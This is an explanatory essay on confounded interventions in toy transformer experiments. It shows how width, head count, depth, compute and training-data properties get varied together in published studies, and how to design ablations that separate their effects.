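# Confounded interventions in toy-model experiments, and how to design clean ablations

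## What a toy-model experiment can show, and how it becomes confounded

A toy model is a neural network small enough for researchers to train many times and inspect closely, usually on synthetic data. To find out why a capability appears, researchers change something about the data, the network or the training, train again, and compare the results. Anything the experimenter sets, such as the size of the network, is a factor, and the values it takes are its levels. Comparing two networks that differ in only one factor tests that factor directly. If several factors changed together, the comparison is confounded, because each could have caused the difference and researchers can't tell from the results which of them was responsible. This happens easily, since a researcher who sets a harder task often also builds a bigger network and trains it for longer.

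### Why researchers train toy models

The most obvious reason to use toy models is cost. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2 (Allen-Zhu, 2025) estimates that training one language model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on a trillion tokens of text costs roughly $100,000, so nobody trains the same network a hundred times to see how much of its score was luck. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) uses networks of about 12,000 parameters, which can be trained hundreds of times in minutes.

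Small tasks also let researchers measure results without guesswork. Ootani's tasks have at most a few hundred possible inputs, so every check can test the network on all of them, and a researcher can read all 12,000 of the network's weights. Ootani can also calculate the best accuracy any learner could reach on the held-out questions, given what the training examples reveal. Comparing the network's accuracy with this ceiling shows whether the network could have done better or whether the training examples contained too little information.

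Toy models also give experimenters control over the data. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1, compares synthetic tasks to the frictionless planes and vacuum chambers of physics. In ordinary language-model training at a scale that universities can afford (1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens), a new random initialization or a reshuffling of the data can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while the improvements that designers hope to detect are often about 2 points. A synthetic task that exercises one skill, with unlimited clean examples, can show differences that this noise would hide.

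### Inside a transformer and its training run

Most toy models in this line of work are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or, in some toy tasks, whole images and their labels. It turns each token into a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and each one before it, then uses the weights to combine information from those tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network, then processes each token's numbers separately. Some toy models omit the MLPs to make the attention easier to study.

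Heads and MLPs add their output to a token's existing numbers, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the standard design, the heads divide the width equally, so the size of each head, called the head dimension, is the width divided by the number of heads. For example, a width of 64 and 4 heads give a head dimension of 16.

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Weight decay pulls all the weights a little towards zero at each step. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the examples, so the same settings with a new seed produce a different network.

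These settings can determine whether a capability appears at all. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 2 layers, width 128 and 4 heads to fill in missing entries of arithmetic tables. It generalised only when the learning rate was within a range spanning about a factor of ten. With weight decay added, it needed less than half as many examples as with most of the other changes they tried.

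### Four phenomena that toy models are used to study

In-context learning (ICL) means using examples in the prompt to answer, without changing the weights. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested ICL with handwritten characters. The network sees eight labelled images, four from each of two character classes that never occurred in training, and must then label a ninth. The labels, 0 and 1, are reassigned at random for every sequence, so remembering the training labels doesn't help. Accuracy is measured over only those two answers, so guessing gives 50%.

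In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. To measure it, Chan and colleagues showed the model a familiar character, with no examples of it in the prompt, and asked for its usual label. Random guessing would usually be right 1 time in 1,600. In their first experiments, changes to the data that strengthened ICL weakened IWL. The two coexisted when a few classes were very common and most were rare, as with words in natural language.

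An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Given the tokens A B … A, it raises the probability of B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before. The induction head finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and copies that earlier token. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) saw these heads form in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning (ICL) improved sharply, in every model with more than one layer. They also noted a possible confound, which is that the networks might have learned at that moment to combine layers in general, and this would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* supports the link by tracing ICL in a minimal attention-only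 network to the abrupt formation of an induction head, which then competes with in-weights learning (IWL). *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models train, cites findings that complicate the link. ICL can be confined to an early stage of training, and language models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it.

Grokking is when a network generalises only long after fitting its training data. In the best-known example, Power and colleagues trained a network on division modulo 97, with weight decay switched off to emphasise the delay. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the training examples before 1,000 steps, but took close to 1,000,000 steps to catch up on unseen examples. Anyone who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

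### Two meanings of "ablation"

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) traces the technical use of "ablation" to Newell, who proposed removing parts of a complex system to learn what each contributes. In neural-network research, the term now covers two kinds of experiment. In a training ablation, the researcher removes or changes an element of the setup and retrains the network from scratch. In a component ablation, the researcher disables part of a trained network, such as one attention head, and measures the effect.

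Retraining a network without a part and disabling that part in a finished network can give opposite impressions of how much it matters. DETR, a transformer that locates objects in images, lost 3.9 percentage points of precision when its designers retrained it without any encoder blocks, which first process the image. From results like that one, Hütten and colleagues expected the encoder's attention to matter less than the other parts they planned to disable. But when they set half of its weights to zero in the finished network, the overlap between predicted and true object outlines fell by 39 points, the largest loss from disabling any of the parts. The two scores measure different things, so the sizes of the losses are not directly comparable. A likely reason for the unexpected ranking is that a network can learn to work without a part during training but has no chance to adapt when the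 part is disabled afterward.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ran both kinds of ablation on a small transformer with eight heads in its second layer. After training, switching off any one of those heads barely reduced accuracy; removing the strongest lowered it by about 1%. But the strongest head alone, with the other seven off, still reached 98%. The heads were therefore redundant, and the small drop from removing one doesn't show that it contributes little. For the training ablation, they kept only one second-layer head active from the first step. The network learned the task with any of the eight, but more slowly than with all of them. The extra heads therefore sped up learning in this network, which neither after-training test could have shown.

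### A running example: two models, three differences

Suppose a researcher trains two transformers on labelled images and gives both the two-way ICL test. The models and their scores are invented, but the class counts and the smaller width are ones Chan and colleagues used.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Image classes in training | 100 | 1,600 |
| Width | 64 | 128 |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 8 |
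| ICL accuracy (chance is 50%) | 52% | 90% |

The 38-point gap between A and B does not specifically support the researcher's conclusion that more classes produce in-context learning, because many other explanations predict the same gap. The conclusion is still plausible, since Chan and colleagues saw in-context learning improve as they went from 100 classes to 1,600.

- A hundred labels may be easy to memorise, so that A had little to gain from reading the prompt. This is the researcher's own explanation.
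- Each class may have been too rare for B to memorise. If both runs contain the same number of images, each of B's classes turns up a sixteenth as often as each of A's. Rarity and variety are different causes, and in the experiment of Chan and colleagues, too, classes became rarer as they became more numerous.
- B's greater width may have given each token room to carry an image, a label and a record of its neighbour.
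- Eight heads per layer may offer more chances than four for an induction head to form early.
- The learning rate may have suited B better, especially if the researcher chose it on B and reused it for A.
- A may have needed more steps, or may have acquired the skill and lost it again before the test.
- More classes may help only in a network that is wide enough to benefit. When one factor's effect depends on the level of another in this way, statisticians speak of an interaction.

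The effect of better tuning can be mistaken for the effect of a new architecture. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of language-modelling gains that researchers had credited to new architectures but that came from better-tuned settings. With equally careful tuning, a largely unmodified design from 1997 performed best. More recently, Allen-Zhu's Part 4.2 reports that a standard 8-billion-parameter baseline, after careful tuning, scored 2.5 points above Nvidia's own baseline for the same data and budget.

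A natural response to the invented result is to repeat the experiment with more seeds, which reduces the effect of luck. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 6 points across seeds. With *n* seeds for each model, the standard error of the gap is 6 × √(2/*n*), which is 3 points at 8 seeds each and 1 point at 72. After 144 training runs, the researcher knows the gap to within about two points.

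The explanations remain exactly where they were. Leave tuning and timing aside, and write *c*, *w* and *h* for the changes in accuracy that the classes, the width and the heads would each produce alone, starting from A. Write *i* for whatever appears only when they combine. Then

*c* + *w* + *h* + *i* = 90 − 52 = 38.

This is one equation with four unknowns. It holds if the classes account for the whole difference (*c* = 38, the rest zero), if the width does, or if *c* = 10, *w* = 5, *h* = 3 and *i* = 20. Running more seeds would estimate the 38 more precisely but wouldn't add a second equation. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, written for psychiatric and behavioural research, likewise says that pooling estimates from studies that share a method removes some error but leaves any consistent bias. Training one new network with B's 1,600 classes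 and A's width and head count would help more than training another hundred copies of A and B, because comparing it with A would estimate *c* separately. Three factors at two levels each make eight combinations, and A and B cover only two of them.

### Three questions about one gap

Whether a change mattered, which part of it mattered, and whether it would matter in other models are separate questions. Papers often answer one of them and word the conclusion as if they had answered another.

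König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the question of whether a change mattered an exact form by treating the change as a medical trial treats a drug. For a training recipe ψ, a change *a* and an outcome *y*, the effect of the change is

τ = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. In the running example ψ is A's recipe, *a* is everything that turns A into B, and the estimate of τ is 38 points. With enough seeds that is a sound causal result, because the researcher set every difference between the two networks. It is the effect of the whole package.

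Knowing the effect of the whole package is enough for some purposes, such as deciding whether to deploy A or B. As Biderman and colleagues observe, what counts as a confounder and what counts as noise depends on what one is trying to explain, and researchers often make that choice without stating it. The confound becomes a problem when researchers treat a claim about the package as a claim about the number of classes.

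Finding out which part of a change mattered requires runs that vary the parts separately, and even careful large studies change some parts together. Allen-Zhu's Part 4.2 compares a standard transformer with one that adds "Canon layers", which mix information between neighbouring tokens. Each pair uses the same data, data order, seed, depth and width, but the modified network also applies its position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. The headline gain of 0.8 to 1.5 points on an average of 13 benchmarks therefore reflects both changes together, and Allen-Zhu examines the position encoding in separate comparisons. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that even a clean ablation measures only what a component contributes on one benchmark. It does not establish that the component would help on another, or that the components act independently.

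Toy models generally provide weak evidence about whether an effect would appear in other models. König and colleagues rate experiments on small stand-in models as strong on reliability and on cause and effect, but weak on generalising to the target model. They argue that no number of small experiments can settle whether an effect generalises, so someone has to train the larger model.

Ootani retested three findings from 12,000-parameter networks at 1 million and 50 million parameters, fixing the criteria for success before the runs. Two findings held. No network beat its calculated ceiling in 144 tests, and at every size, a measure of conflict between the roles of a task's two inputs predicted how late grokking came. The third finding, that a moderate amount of weight decay works best, failed even at 12,000 parameters. Ootani attributes this to a difference in procedure, since the earlier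 networks had been pretrained and the new ones started from scratch. If Ootani had rerun only the 50-million-parameter case, both size and procedure would have changed, and the failure would have looked like an effect of size. The tasks stayed tiny throughout, so the experiment tested the findings on larger networks but not on larger problems.

Allen-Zhu found that predictions about architectures from synthetic tasks and networks under 100 million parameters largely held in 64 training runs at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, although the same researcher designed both the small tests and the large ones. The larger runs also did not show some differences that the toy models did. When asked to combine two facts stated in a few short sentences, without writing out intermediate steps, none of the larger models reliably beat guessing, so those runs could not rank the architectures on a skill that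 the small synthetic tasks had already distinguished them on.

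## Changing width, head count or model size

In the running example, model B has twice the width of model A and twice as many heads. The obvious way to separate the two is to change one and leave everything else alone. A standard transformer doesn't allow this, because

width = head count × head dimension.

Anyone who sets two of these has also set the third. The four combinations of the example's widths and head counts have these head dimensions:

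| | 4 heads | 8 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 16 (model A) | 8 |
| Width 128 | 32 | 16 (model B) |

Adding heads to A halves the dimension of each head, and widening A doubles it. A head compares two tokens using a query and a key, then passes on information in a value. All three are vectors whose length is the head dimension, so a smaller head can draw fewer distinctions and pass on less information.

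Changing the width also changes the number of parameters. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (2024) gives the usual count. Attention has four weight matrices per layer, each with width × (head dimension × head count) entries. The MLP has two, each with width × hidden size entries, and the hidden size is usually four times the width. In the standard design, head dimension × head count equals the width, so each layer has 4 × width² + 8 × width², or about 12 × width², parameters. That is 49,152 per layer at width 64 and 196,608 at width 128. Dividing the same width among more heads adds no parameters, because the count depends only on the product of head count and head dimension.

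### The options

A researcher can escape the identity by giving attention a size of its own. The last attention matrix converts the heads' combined output back to the network's width, so the combined size of the heads can be anything. That leaves four ways to change model A:

| Change to model A | Result | Held fixed | Also moves | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More heads, same width | Width 64, 8 heads of 8 | Width, parameters | Head dimension halves | Is this width better divided into more, smaller heads? |
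| More heads of the same size | Width 128, 8 heads of 16 | Head dimension | Width doubles, parameters × 4 | Do more heads help, together with the width that holds them? |
| More width, same head count | Width 128, 4 heads of 32 | Head count | Head dimension doubles, parameters × 4 | Does width help, together with larger heads? |
| More heads, attention size set separately | Width 64, 8 heads of 16 | Width, head dimension | Parameters × 1.33 | Do more heads help, together with their extra weights? |

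The last option comes closest to changing head count alone, but each layer has 65,536 parameters instead of 49,152. Halving the MLP's hidden size from 256 to 128 would restore the original count but also change the MLP.

Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, used this option on two text-classification tasks. They kept the width at 128 and the head dimension at 16, and compared 10 heads with 32. On sentiment classification, the 10-head network averaged 82.13% over ten seeds and the 32-head network 81.95%, which is equivalent within the one-point margin they had set in advance. If the 32-head network had scored higher, the extra attention weights could have been responsible. Equivalent scores are easier to interpret, because they mean that neither the extra heads nor the extra weights helped, unless one did harm and cancelled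 the other's benefit. The second task adds little, because both networks scored about 70%, and always choosing the more common answer scores 68.4%.

Changing the head count can also change the order of the training data, as Boya and colleagues found. Their program drew the initial weights and then the data order from the same random number generator. A network with more heads used more random numbers, so runs with the same seed but different head counts got their data in different orders. The researchers gave the data loader its own seed to fix this. The initial weights still can't match, because the matrices have different shapes.

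Published sweeps often change a second factor that their names leave out. In *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026), "width scaling" uses widths of 576, 768 and 1,152 with a fixed head dimension of 64, so the head count also rises from 9 to 18. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) compares a sweep of head dimension with a sweep of head count, and concludes that shrinking heads gives a better tradeoff between performance and efficiency than removing them. Width fell in both sweeps, so neither isolates the effect of the factor it is named for. The informative comparison is between models of equal width, such as 8 heads of dimension 32 and 4 heads of dimension 64, which also have the same parameter count.

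Sweeps of head count at fixed width are ambiguous too. *SAS* (2025) reports one at width 768, with 1 to 96 heads. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 6.08 with one head to 5.82 with 12 and then rose again. The rise could mean that 12 heads are enough, or that heads with fewer than 64 dimensions are too small.

### Two sweeps on two tasks

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two sweeps on the same pair of toy tasks, one at fixed head dimension and the other at fixed width.

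In the linear-map task, the network reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more. Each new bit records whether the sum of three of the original bits is odd or even. The choice of three depends on the new bit's position and stays the same throughout training. Finding those three bits is most of the difficulty. When the researchers biased attention towards their positions, the network learned the task almost immediately.

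The cellular-automata task uses a row of coloured cells that updates repeatedly. A lookup table sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. In the harder version, each sequence follows one of many tables, so the network has to infer which one from the earlier rows. Baherwani and colleagues used one layer for the linear map and four for the automata, because one layer couldn't solve the harder version.

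The first sweep fixed the head dimension at 4, 8 or 16 and added heads, which widened the network. More heads lowered the final loss on both tasks. On the automata, larger heads also lowered it at any given head count. The second sweep held the width at 128 and divided it among 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads, which took the head dimension from 128 down to 1. On the linear map, even 128 heads of size 1 learned quickly. On the automata, that network learned much more slowly than one with fewer, larger heads and ended with a slightly higher loss. Both tasks favoured many small heads, down to a minimum head size that depended on the task.

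The first sweep alone can't show that head count caused the gains, because width and parameter count grew with it. With heads of size 8, going from 8 heads to 16 doubles the width from 64 to 128 and quadruples the parameters in each layer. The second sweep rules out that explanation, because many heads still did well when width and parameter count didn't grow. By itself, though, it can't distinguish a benefit of more heads from a benefit of smaller ones. In the first sweep, larger heads brought diminishing returns, but Baherwani and colleagues report no harm from them, so head count is the likely cause. The trouble with 128 heads on the automata likely came from the head size of 1, since more heads had helped at sizes 4, 8 and 16 in the first sweep.

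Some uncertainty remains, and more sweeps of these two kinds can't remove it. Suppose that doubling the head count, the head dimension and the width improve the score by *a*, *b* and *c*, and that these effects simply add. Then:

- Adding heads of a fixed size measures *a* + *c*.
- Enlarging a fixed number of heads measures *b* + *c*.
- Dividing a fixed width among more heads measures *a* − *b*.

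The third result is the first minus the second, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns. If the measurements were 3, 1 and 2, then *a* = 3, *b* = 1, *c* = 0 would fit, and so would *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 2. Head count could even have no effect, but then *b* would have to be −2, meaning that larger heads do real harm. Separating all three effects requires a network in which the identity doesn't hold, as in the last row of the table of options.

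To explain why the minimum head size depends on the task, Baherwani and colleagues suggest that more heads give the network more independent chances to find a useful pattern, but that the automata also require each head to hold information about the rule. The arithmetic of a head of size 1 is consistent with this. Such a head scores each earlier token by multiplying two numbers, so it can pick out the token with the largest key, or the smallest if the query is negative. This lets it attend to one fixed position and copy one bit, and 128 such heads can easily cover 16 positions. But a single number can hold little evidence about a lookup table, which has 64 entries when there are four colours. The comparison between tasks is itself confounded, because the automata networks also had four times as many layers.

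Larger models can favour the opposite division, into fewer, wider heads. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) compares language models of 0.6 billion parameters with 16 heads of dimension 128, 8 of 256 or 4 of 512 in the layers that attend to the whole text. Parameters and attention compute were equal, and training loss barely differed. Average scores for retrieving information from long texts were 31, 35 and 41 respectively. With three runs per design and large differences between runs, the ten-point gap is less than twice its standard error. At 3 billion parameters the score rose from 36 to 51, with one run each.

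Tokui and colleagues then varied the query/key dimension and the value dimension separately, keeping 8 heads throughout. The model scored 38 with 512-dimensional queries and keys and 128-dimensional values, and 31 with those sizes swapped. Much of the benefit of a larger head therefore seems to come from finer comparisons between tokens, which would not be visible if both dimensions were always changed together.

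### A predicted number of heads

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation*, also tried both a fixed head dimension and a fixed width, on a task where theory suggests how many heads should be enough. The network reads a sequence of random vectors, finds the largest value along each of four fixed directions, and adds the four maxima. They proved that a one-layer transformer can approximate functions of this kind efficiently with one head per maximum. With fewer heads, one head has to handle several maxima. Since it can only output a weighted average of the tokens, the MLP has to separate the maxima, which can take an enormous number of parameters on long sequences.

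For sequences of 128 vectors, they measured these errors, as a share of the variance in the correct answers:

| Heads | Head dimension fixed at 8 | Total width fixed at about 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.00048 |
| 4 | 0.0000052 | 0.00000057 |
| 5 | 0.0000040 | 0.00000027 |

Whether or not the network widens, the error drops sharply between three heads and four, about 300-fold in one column and 800-fold in the other. The position of this drop is the useful result. The errors aren't directly comparable between columns, because the first column gives averages over seeds and the second probably gives the best seed. In the four-head row, both columns describe the same design, since four heads of dimension 8 make a width of 32, yet their errors differ ninefold.

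Changing the task was an even better control. With three maxima instead of four, the drop moved to three heads. If width or head size had caused the drop, there would be no reason for its position to depend on the number of maxima.

The theorem itself is less help at this scale. For *s* heads of size *n*, fewer than the *D* maxima, and a sequence of length *T*, it says that reaching an error of ε takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^*k* parameters, where

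*k* = (*T*/4 − *s* − *D* + 1) / ((*n* + 1)*s* + 1) − 1.

With *T* = 128, *D* = 4 and three heads of 8, *k* is 26/28 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so the bound imposes no constraint. The sharp improvement at the fourth head is an experimental finding that fits the theory's reasoning, but the bound doesn't imply it.

Yu and colleagues extended the claim to real data only with the head dimension fixed, and the evidence there is weaker. On a text-retrieval task with 64 candidate passages, they increased the number of 32-dimensional heads from 1 to 16, which also increased the width from 32 to 512. Training accuracy rose from 15% to 99.6%, and they placed the threshold near 12 heads. Accuracy on unseen queries peaked at 13.7% with two heads and fell to 8.8% with 16. A wider network's greater ability to memorise its training set would explain these results equally well.

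D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, also predicted how many heads a task should need. Each token in their sequences depends on the token a certain number of steps back, and the network has to infer that number from the sequence. Their hand-built solution uses one second-layer head per possible distance. They fixed the query and key size at 32 regardless of width, so adding heads did not shrink the queries and keys. With five possible distances, trained networks improved as heads were added, up to five, and then stopped improving. This matches the prediction, but networks with five heads were already close to the best possible performance, so more heads could have helped only a little.

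### Depth against width

A researcher can also enlarge a network by adding layers. Since each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, two layers of width 128 and eight layers of width 64 both come to 393,216. The two networks can still do different things, because the deeper one can perform more operations in sequence.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that language models with the same number of parameters differed in loss by only a few per cent across a wide range of shapes. The parameter count left out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers. The exceptions were networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions, so the result may not hold for toy models, many of which have one layer.

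More recent sweeps find a best depth in the middle. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports these losses for language models of about 1.1 billion parameters:

| Layers | 12 | 24 | 48 | 64 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 2,560 | 1,792 | 1,280 | 1,152 | 1,024 |
| Loss | 2.847 | 2.821 | 2.839 | 2.897 | 2.978 |

Someone who trained only the 12- and 24-layer models would conclude that depth helps, but training only the last two would lead to the opposite conclusion. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares just two depths, 9 and 36 layers at 1.01 billion parameters, and finds the deeper model better. The best depth could still lie anywhere between the two or beyond 36 layers. In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), standard transformers of 374 and 778 million parameters did best at 24 layers, among depths from 16 to 64.

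In toy models, adding layers can help on one task and hurt on another. Baherwani and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping width at 128 and the number of heads at 8. On the linear map, networks of 8 or 12 layers failed to learn within 10,000 steps, although a single layer succeeded. On the automata with 64 lookup tables, every increase in depth helped, but with only one table, extra layers made no difference. The deeper networks had more parameters, so having too few can't explain the failures on the linear map. Poor tuning might explain them, since the best learning rate can change with a network's shape.

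Theory gives a reason for such reversals. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer that infers a linear rule from examples in the prompt. If the inputs have the same statistical structure in every prompt, the network can store that structure in its weights, and one layer is enough once prompts are long. If the structure changes from prompt to prompt, depth helps however long the prompts are. In that case, width and depth contribute separate terms to the loss, so total parameter count doesn't determine performance.

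### Matching by parameters, compute or active parameters

To find out whether B's advantage is simply a matter of size, a researcher might look for a narrow network that matches it. The usual estimate of training compute, which *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) sets out, is 6 × parameters × training tokens. If B has two layers, a network of width 64 can match it in some respects but never in all:

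| Network of width 64, relative to B | Parameters | Compute | Training tokens | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, same training | ¼ | ¼ | equal | equal |
| Eight layers, same training | equal | equal | equal | × 4 |
| Two layers, four times the training | ¼ | equal | × 4 | equal |

With the eight-layer network, depth could also explain the result. The longer-trained network sees each image class four times as often, which could strengthen memorisation. Even the eight-layer match is incomplete, because that network has to hold twice as many intermediate values in memory during training.

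The compute estimate leaves out the work of comparing every token with every other. As a fraction of the estimate, this work is roughly sequence length ÷ (6 × width). That is about 4% for a 17-token prompt at width 64 and 133% for 1,024 tokens at width 128.

Embeddings can distort a parameter match in the same way. Boya and colleagues' 10-head network had 69% fewer attention parameters than the 32-head one but only 13% fewer in total, because about four-fifths of its parameters were outside the attention and MLP layers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, depth appeared to matter much more when the parameter count included embeddings.

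In some designs, compute per token is not proportional to the number of stored parameters. A mixture-of-experts network has several MLPs per layer and sends each token through only some of them. A layer of width 64 with eight MLPs of the usual size stores 278,528 parameters, but if each token uses one MLP, only 49,152 are active for that token, ignoring the small part that chooses the MLP. A standard transformer with equal active parameters does similar computation per token but has far less room to store facts, while one with equal stored parameters does several times the computation. *Loopback Transformer* tests designs with the opposite imbalance, which pass each token twice through a shared stack. The stack stores 56–58% of the parameters in the standard transformer's layers, but using it twice takes about 12–16% more compute than those layers do.

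Some researchers instead keep a network's proportions constant as it grows. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) warns that a sweep over parameter count alone confounds size with shape. Its five networks, from 1.3 to 84 million parameters, all have a width of 128 times the number of layers and a head dimension of 64. Such a sweep shows the effect of growing a network of this shape, but the result can't be attributed to width, depth or head count individually, because all three quadruple.

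When the claim concerns a practical benefit, that benefit can determine what to match. *N-vium* (2026) introduces a design for faster text generation that needs more training compute per token than a standard network with the same number of parameters. For a fairer test, the paper compares it with a standard network whose depth was chosen to give about the same generation speed, and which was trained for more steps to equalize total training compute. The new design still had lower perplexity, even though the standard network had seen more data.

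## Changing one property of the training data at a time

Changing the data raises the same difficulty as changing the width. In the running example, model B trained on sixteen times as many image classes as model A, and

number of classes × exposures per class = total examples.

A researcher can freely set only two of these three quantities, since the third follows from them: the number of classes, the number of training queries, and the number of exposures per class. A class gets one exposure each time it is the one to be labelled. If each network answers a million queries during training, each class gets 10,000 exposures when there are 100 classes, but only 625 when there are 1,600.

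### Which quantity to match

| Held fixed | Comparison | Also changes | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total examples | 100 classes × 10,000 against 1,600 × 625 | Each class becomes 16 times rarer | Is it better to spread this much training over more classes? |
| Exposures per class | 100 × 10,000 against 1,600 × 10,000 | Training takes 16 times as long | Do more classes help if the network sees each one equally often? |
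| Number of classes | 1,600 × 625 against 1,600 × 10,000 | Training takes 16 times as long | Does seeing each class more often help? |

Three training runs are enough for all three rows. They still can't fully isolate the effect of the number of classes, because there are again three quantities and only two independent comparisons. Uneven class frequencies partly solve this problem, because the identity fixes only the average number of exposures, so a single network can see some classes often and others rarely.

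The same arithmetic applies to individual examples, which a network sees once per pass through the training set. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares training sets of different sizes on a parity task, in which the answer depends on whether the sum of certain input bits is odd or even. It reports results with the number of steps held fixed and with the number of passes held fixed. In 10,000 steps of 256 examples, a network makes about 107 passes through a training set of 24,000 examples but only 11 through one of 240,000. With steps fixed, networks overfitted small sets and barely learned large ones. When the number of steps grew with the set to allow 320 passes in every case, the larger set was still harder to learn in at least one setting, so too few passes can't be the whole explanation there.

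Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, faced the same choice with whole tasks. They trained transformers on up to 16 integer tasks, such as addition and finding remainders, and held the number of training steps fixed. Each network saw 1.28 million examples in total, or about 160,000 per task with 8 tasks and 80,000 with 16. They then fine-tuned each network on twenty examples of a new task, subtracting 1 from a number. The 8-task network reached 72% accuracy and the 16-task network 21%. Doubling the 16-task network's training gave it as many examples per task as the 8-task network and raised its accuracy to 36%. Reduced exposure to each task therefore seems to account for about 15 points of the 51-point gap.

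Which tasks were in the set mattered more than how many there were. The 4-task network scored only 0.3%, so a plot of accuracy against the number of tasks would show a large gain from four tasks to eight. But the larger set included adding 1 to a number, and the smaller one didn't. When Meng and colleagues removed the add-1 task from the eight, accuracy fell from 72% to 17%. Removing it also gave each of the other seven tasks about a seventh more practice, but the extra practice is unlikely to have caused such a drop.

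Even under a single matching rule, whether repeated or fresh data works better depends on the problem. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of updates, language models learned more from repeated passes over a small set of worked reasoning examples than from fewer passes over a large one. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reports the opposite for sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler features. An autoencoder trained with one pass over 128 million tokens captured 64% of the variance in that activity, while one trained with 128 passes over a million tokens captured 58%.

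### What else changed in Chan and colleagues' experiments

Chan and colleagues ran the best-known data experiments on in-context learning (ICL). They trained a transformer with 12 layers, a width of 64 and 8 heads on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Training sequences have the same format as the ICL test, with eight labelled images and a query to label. In most of the experiments, each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can either memorise the labels or copy them from the prompt. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, with three or five seeds per condition.

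| Change to the data | ICL | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | Stronger | Copying from the prompt works more often |
| 100 to 1,600 classes | Stronger | Each class becomes rarer |
| 12,800 classes, made by rotating and flipping images | Stronger still | Some images acquire several labels |
| More labels per class | Stronger | Each pairing of class and label becomes rarer |
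| More variation within a class | Mostly stronger | Matching images within the prompt becomes harder |
| More skewed class frequencies | Weaker | The labels used in the ICL test become more common |

In a bursty sequence, three of the eight labelled images show the same character as the query. Three more show a second character, so the network can't succeed by always giving the most common label. In the other sequences the images are random, so with 1,600 classes the query's character appears among the eight about once in 200 sequences. Burstiness determines how often the prompt contains the answer. All classes remain equally common overall, so rarity can't explain the improvement.

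The accompanying fall in in-weights learning (IWL) is harder to interpret. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that non-bursty training sequences have the same form as the IWL test. That form is new to a network trained only on bursty sequences, so the network may score badly even on labels it has partly memorised.

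Chan and colleagues kept 90% of sequences bursty when they varied the number of classes. They also found that the rarity of each class didn't explain the loss of IWL, since the network with 1,600 classes memorised much more slowly even after they allowed for the number of exposures. This check covers only memorisation, though, so it doesn't show whether ICL improved because there were more classes or because each class was rarer.

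Comparing networks at different training steps to match their exposures per class can introduce another difference. A network with 1,600 classes has had as many exposures per class at step 500,000 as a network with 100 classes has had at step 31,250. But the learning rate in these experiments is inversely proportional to the square root of the step number, so it is only a quarter as large at the later step.

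To go beyond Omniglot's 1,623 characters, the researchers counted each rotated or mirrored version of a character as a new class. They kept altered copies of training characters out of the test set, but warned that a circle, which looks the same in all eight orientations, would appear under eight different labels. Their experiments showed that having several labels per class strengthens ICL, so the gain at 12,800 classes may not come from the number of classes alone.

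In those label experiments, each class had several possible labels, and one was chosen at random for each sequence. With four labels per class, a network relying on memory alone would be right about a quarter of the time. The label stayed the same within a sequence, so copying it from the prompt remained reliable. ICL grew as memorisation became less useful, but each class-label pairing also became rarer, so these experiments don't establish which change caused the growth.

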